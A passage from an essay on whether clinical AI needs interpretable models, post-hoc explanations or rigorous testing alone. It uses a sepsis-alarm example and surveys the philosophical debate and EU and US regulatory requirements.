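As with the hypotheses that scientists test, an explanation does not have to be faithful to be useful in this way. Confirming that the mole has the feature gives the dermatologist evidence about the mole, but not evidence that the network will be right about the next one. To judge the model from an explanation, a doctor has to make a further inference, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study would have had to do when they saw that a model was responding to bone density.

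Checking also takes knowledge, which may be why experience matters so much. Junior doctors gained the most from He and colleagues' good explanations and seemed to lose the most from the shuffled ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of following the AI uncritically were about 90% lower for residents at the higher of two training levels. But experts can also rely on AI too little. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgment, even when the AI's advice was correct.

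The task also limited how much an explanation could add. Once the neurosurgeons had seen the predictions, they were already about as accurate as the network, so the heat maps could help substantially only by helping them spot the network's errors, of which there were three in 25 scans. An experiment to test whether explanations help doctors catch errors would need to include many more wrong predictions than a good model normally makes.

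## Whether clinical use calls for interpretability, explanation or testing alone

Sepsis alarms are wrong far more often than the network that graded brain tumors, so doctors who use one must regularly decide whether to overrule it. Suppose the alarm goes off for a 58-year-old patient who had a hip operation yesterday and now has a temperature of 38.2 °C and a pulse of 108. The doctor believes the alarm is false, because the patient is breathing normally and had been walking with a physiotherapist just before a nurse took the pulse. Ignoring a true alarm could delay urgently needed antibiotics, while acting on a false one would mean unnecessary tests and drugs.

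Writers on medical AI disagree about what this doctor needs. Some think rigorous testing of the alarm is enough. Others want a model the doctor can read, and still others defend post-hoc explanations despite their imperfections.

### Testing, and the comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London compares black boxes to drugs that work for unknown reasons. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), who argue against London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote two of the examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London's argument runs roughly as follows:

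1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody can explain if good tests show that it works.
2. A black box model resembles such a treatment in the ways that matter.
3. Choosing a less accurate tool puts patients at risk, unless it has some other benefit that makes up for this.
4. Doctors may therefore use a well-tested black box, and should not prefer a less accurate model just because it is simpler.

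London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" and points out that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long favored radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 article, where they called current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care. In passages quoted in Mayo's *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), they object that explanations come with no guarantee of performance. Doctors trust acetaminophen because of many randomized trials, despite competing theories of how it works, and Ghassemi and colleagues want equally rigorous tests of AI in as many different populations as possible. Ghassemi still thinks explanations are useful for auditing models for flaws and biases,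 according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that a post-hoc explanation may not give the actual reasons for a model's output. They say users gain "ersatz understanding" from such explanations, which could even mislead people investigating a mistake. They want regulators to rely more on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the model. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, but they know that a regulator approved the drugs and that other experts keep checking them.

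Test results would give the doctor with the doubtful alarm a starting probability. Suppose one in five patients with this score has sepsis, similar to what Wong and colleagues found among patients flagged by Epic's newer model. The odds of sepsis are then 1 to 4, and the doctor can adjust them for facts the model does not have. If a recent walk is four times as common among false alarms as among true ones, the odds fall to 1 to 16, a chance of about 6%.

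The normal breathing is harder to deal with. If the doctor adjusts for it in the same way, the chance falls to 1.5%. But if the model already used the breathing rate to calculate its score, this adjustment counts the same evidence twice, and 6% is the better estimate. The doctor can't tell from the test results which figure to use.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes a general version of this difficulty, the "reconciliation problem", which it credits to Krishnan. On this account, doctors who cannot understand a model's reasoning cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with it. That seems slightly too strong, since the test results and a list of the model's inputs would give this doctor most of what is needed to resolve the disagreement.

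A randomized trial might also show that fewer patients die on wards that use the alarm, which would be a good reason for the hospital to install it. But if doctors in the trial could overrule the alarm, the result combines cases where they followed it with cases where they ignored it, and does not show whether a doctor should follow it in a particular case.

The comparison with drugs is limited because machine learning, unlike aspirin, can produce a diagnosis that conflicts with the doctor's. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) observe that machine learning often provides a second opinion, whereas other technologies often work as tools that supplement care. A drug is also chemically the same in every hospital, but the share of flagged patients who had sepsis varied twofold between the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

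London argues that developers should test a model on varied data, run trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking the model once it is in use. Hospitals should use it only for the decisions it has been tested on, which would have ruled out using the pneumonia model to decide whom to send home. This argument gives doctors no reason to trust a black box that has not been tested this way, and few products met the standard when Babic and colleagues wrote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most medical AI devices because they were substantially equivalent to something already on the market, usually without requiring a clinical trial.

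### Readable models and how doctors respond to them

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that accuracy matters, but they argue that a model helps patients only through what clinicians do with its outputs, and that clinicians often respond badly to outputs they cannot understand. Experts are especially likely to reject an algorithm's advice, even when following it would give better results overall. This "algorithmic aversion" is also more common when users have seen the algorithm make a mistake or when it seems opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore.

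Suppose a black box detects 90% of sepsis cases and a readable score detects 80%, with equally many false alarms. If doctors act on 60% of the black box's correct alarms and 75% of the score's, they respond to 54% of all sepsis cases with the black box and 60% with the score. The black box would be better if doctors acted on fewer than 67.5% of the score's correct alarms.

The second premise needs more evidence. In the experiments with clinicians, accepting wrong advice was at least as common a problem as rejecting good advice, and those experiments did not compare readable models with black boxes. If doctors tend to follow any advice a model gives, its accuracy matters even more. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard claim only that a readable model may sometimes serve patients better, and they reject a blanket preference for accuracy. London also wants trials that measure patients' health, so both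 sides could accept the result of a trial that gave some wards the black box and others the readable score.

They also say in a note that they use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. But they criticize post-hoc explanations at length, so their argument best supports models that people can read.

The five-input score described earlier would be very useful to the doctor with the doubtful alarm. The patient gets one point each for the temperature, the pulse and the recent operation, which is just enough for "high risk". The doctor can see that without the point for the pulse, which was taken after a walk, the patient would not be high risk. The doctor can also see that the score already takes the normal breathing into account, by giving no point for it, and that it does not include blood pressure. The doctor could measure the pulse again after the patient has rested, and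 check the blood pressure at the same time.

Reading the score does not show how many patients with two points have sepsis, though, and a doctor who can see grounds for dismissing an alarm may do so too readily. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who does not take sides in the dispute, doubts that readable models are any better tested than others. *The AI/ML Wars* includes the example of a model for choosing chemotherapy for breast cancer patients at Duke University. Mayo does not think the model would count as a black box, but it was in use before anyone had validated it, and its developers had left out data that did not fit.

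For some decisions, Babic and colleagues would require a readable model even if it were less accurate. They imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets scarce dialysis machines. Patients who are denied a machine have a claim to know the rules in advance, and a trial showing that the system saves lives would not satisfy that claim. But the researchers think accuracy matters more than understanding when a model detects abnormal heart rhythms. The sepsis alarm seems closer to the heart-rhythm model, unless the hospital has too few intensive care beds and uses the alarm to allocate them.

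### What an imperfect explanation can add

Joshua Hatherley is an author of both the case for readable models and the 2026 defense of post-hoc explanations. The two papers are compatible because the defense is only that such explanations are one useful tool among several. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring deny that the black box problem is a single problem with a single solution.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations argue mainly that an explanation can help a doctor without reproducing the model's calculation. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often do not match the processes that produced the experts' judgments. The defenders also need evidence that post-hoc explanations do help. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who used a model to find lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than without them. With heat maps, they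 were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so the heat maps did more than make the advice persuasive.

Defenders need this result, but most of the experiments with clinicians did not find it, and Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring agree that researchers still have to work out when explanations help. The comparison with human experts is also imperfect, because a doctor can reconsider when a colleague mentions that the patient had just been walking, while a feature attribution stays the same until someone changes the input and runs the model again.

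An earlier version of the paper, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), gives a good example of what goes wrong when the stated reason is not the real one. A manager rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but the manager would still reject the proposal if someone found the money.

The same thing could happen with the sepsis alarm. Suppose an attribution shows that the pulse counted most towards the alarm and the breathing rate counted slightly against it. The doctor might conclude that the alarm would stop if the patient rested, and that the model has already allowed for the normal breathing. Either conclusion could be wrong, because attributions are poor predictors of what happens when an input changes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that seeing which features influenced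 a model gives a doctor who disagrees with it little reason to change their mind.

The attribution can still suggest what to check. The doctor could take the pulse again at rest, enter the new value and see whether the alarm stops. If it does, the doctor has learned that the alarm depended on the pulse value, but still has to judge whether the patient is ill. Babic and colleagues oppose mandatory explanations but recommend letting users try different inputs like this. They compare it to software that shows how various uncertainties affect the balance of risks and benefits of resuscitating an extremely premature baby, which helps doctors and parents discuss whether to do so.

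Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring think that careful design can reduce overreliance. The software could make doctors record their own judgment before they see the model's, or make them wait thirty seconds, which would hardly matter for a patient with suspected sepsis. It could also show several explanations instead of one, though a busy doctor might find conflicting explanations hard to use. They also adopt Theunissen and Browning's proposal of "institutional explanations", which cover matters such as why anyone should trust the company, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the system's users.

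Some defenders of explanation value it for more than better decisions. Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, opposes the attitude that "whatever heals is right". Herzog argues that AI in medicine should be intelligible and accountable because this supports patients' autonomy, improves contact between patients and physicians, and helps science learn from medical practice. *Inexplicable AI in medicine as a form of epistemic oppression* (2022) goes further and treats the use of black boxes as a form of exclusion that is wrong in itself.

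No trial of the sepsis alarm could refute that last claim, but some patients may not share the priorities behind it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings. The argument also does not show that a post-hoc explanation is the right remedy. A patient who is given a misleading explanation of why the alarm went off is still excluded from the decision, and may not realize it.

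### Different questions for different people

Zednik's framework sorts these demands by matching questions about a model to people's roles in relation to it. Zednik borrows the questions from David Marr, who studied vision and held that explaining a system means saying what it does, why that is appropriate in its environment, how it does it, and where in the physical machinery this happens. The table applies the framework to the sepsis alarm.

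| Role | Person | Main question | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Nurse who enters the readings | What goes in and what comes out? | Instructions, including when to take the pulse |
| Executor | Doctor who decides on treatment | Why does this patient's condition suggest sepsis? | The signs behind the alarm, and how often such alarms are right |
| Decision-subject | Patient | Why did the doctor treat me, or not? | A plain account of the main factors |
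| Examiner | Regulator | Why does it raise alarms, and are its grounds legitimate? | Test results for different groups, and audits |
| Creator | Developer | How does it work, and what should we change? | Access to the model's inner workings |

Only the developer clearly needs interpretability. An attribution may help the nurse find a mistyped value that caused a false alarm, because such a value is more likely to be among the inputs that most affected the model's output. The doctor, the patient and the regulator ask "why" questions about the world, and medical knowledge and test results may be more useful for answering them than a description of the model.

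The framework fits routine alarms better than disputed ones. A doctor who agrees with the alarm may need only to know what it means, but one who disagrees also wants to know whether the model used the breathing rate, which is a question about the model itself. According to *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, pathologists likewise most need an explanation when they disagree with the system.

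*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that Zednik's framework leaves out social and ethical values, as well as people such as ethicists and policy-makers who also assess explanations. In the sepsis case, someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more infection, because even a completely faithful account of the model cannot determine that number.

### What European and US rules require

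Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to "interpret" the output and use it appropriately. The 2021 draft had nearly the same wording, and Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) point out in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* that the draft did not define interpretation or specify which measures would satisfy the law.

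The adopted text does not settle this either. A hospital could interpret the alarm in Broniatowski's sense, without a readable model or a post-hoc explanation, if the instructions explained what a given score means for a patient and how often it is wrong. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output, which seems to permit post-hoc explanations without requiring them.

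The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need outside certification. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the maker of such a sepsis alarm did not yet have these duties in December 2026.

The Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. This is closer to explainability than to interpretability. The right applies only to listed uses, which include the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general, so the patient with the hip operation could probably not rely on it. The listed uses were originally due to be covered from 2 August 2026, and the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for them until December 2027 at the latest.

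Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can already ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them significantly. A doctor decides whether to act on the sepsis alarm, so this right would probably not apply either. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A complete list of a network's weights, which may count as an explanation for Erasmus and colleagues, would therefore not meet the court's standard.

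In 2024, the US FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding guiding principles on transparency. The principles call for clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They define logic as information about how the system reached an output or about the basis for a decision. A readable formula would fit this definition, and a post-hoc explanation might too. A company with neither could presumably say that the logic was not available and supply the test results.

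A 2016 US statute comes closer to requiring reasons. It exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The statute does not specify whether the basis is the model's calculation or the medical evidence for the recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance on this exemption recommended a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, information about the data and the results of validation studies. The guidance did not extend the exemption to alarms for time-critical conditions such as sepsis, partly because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm.
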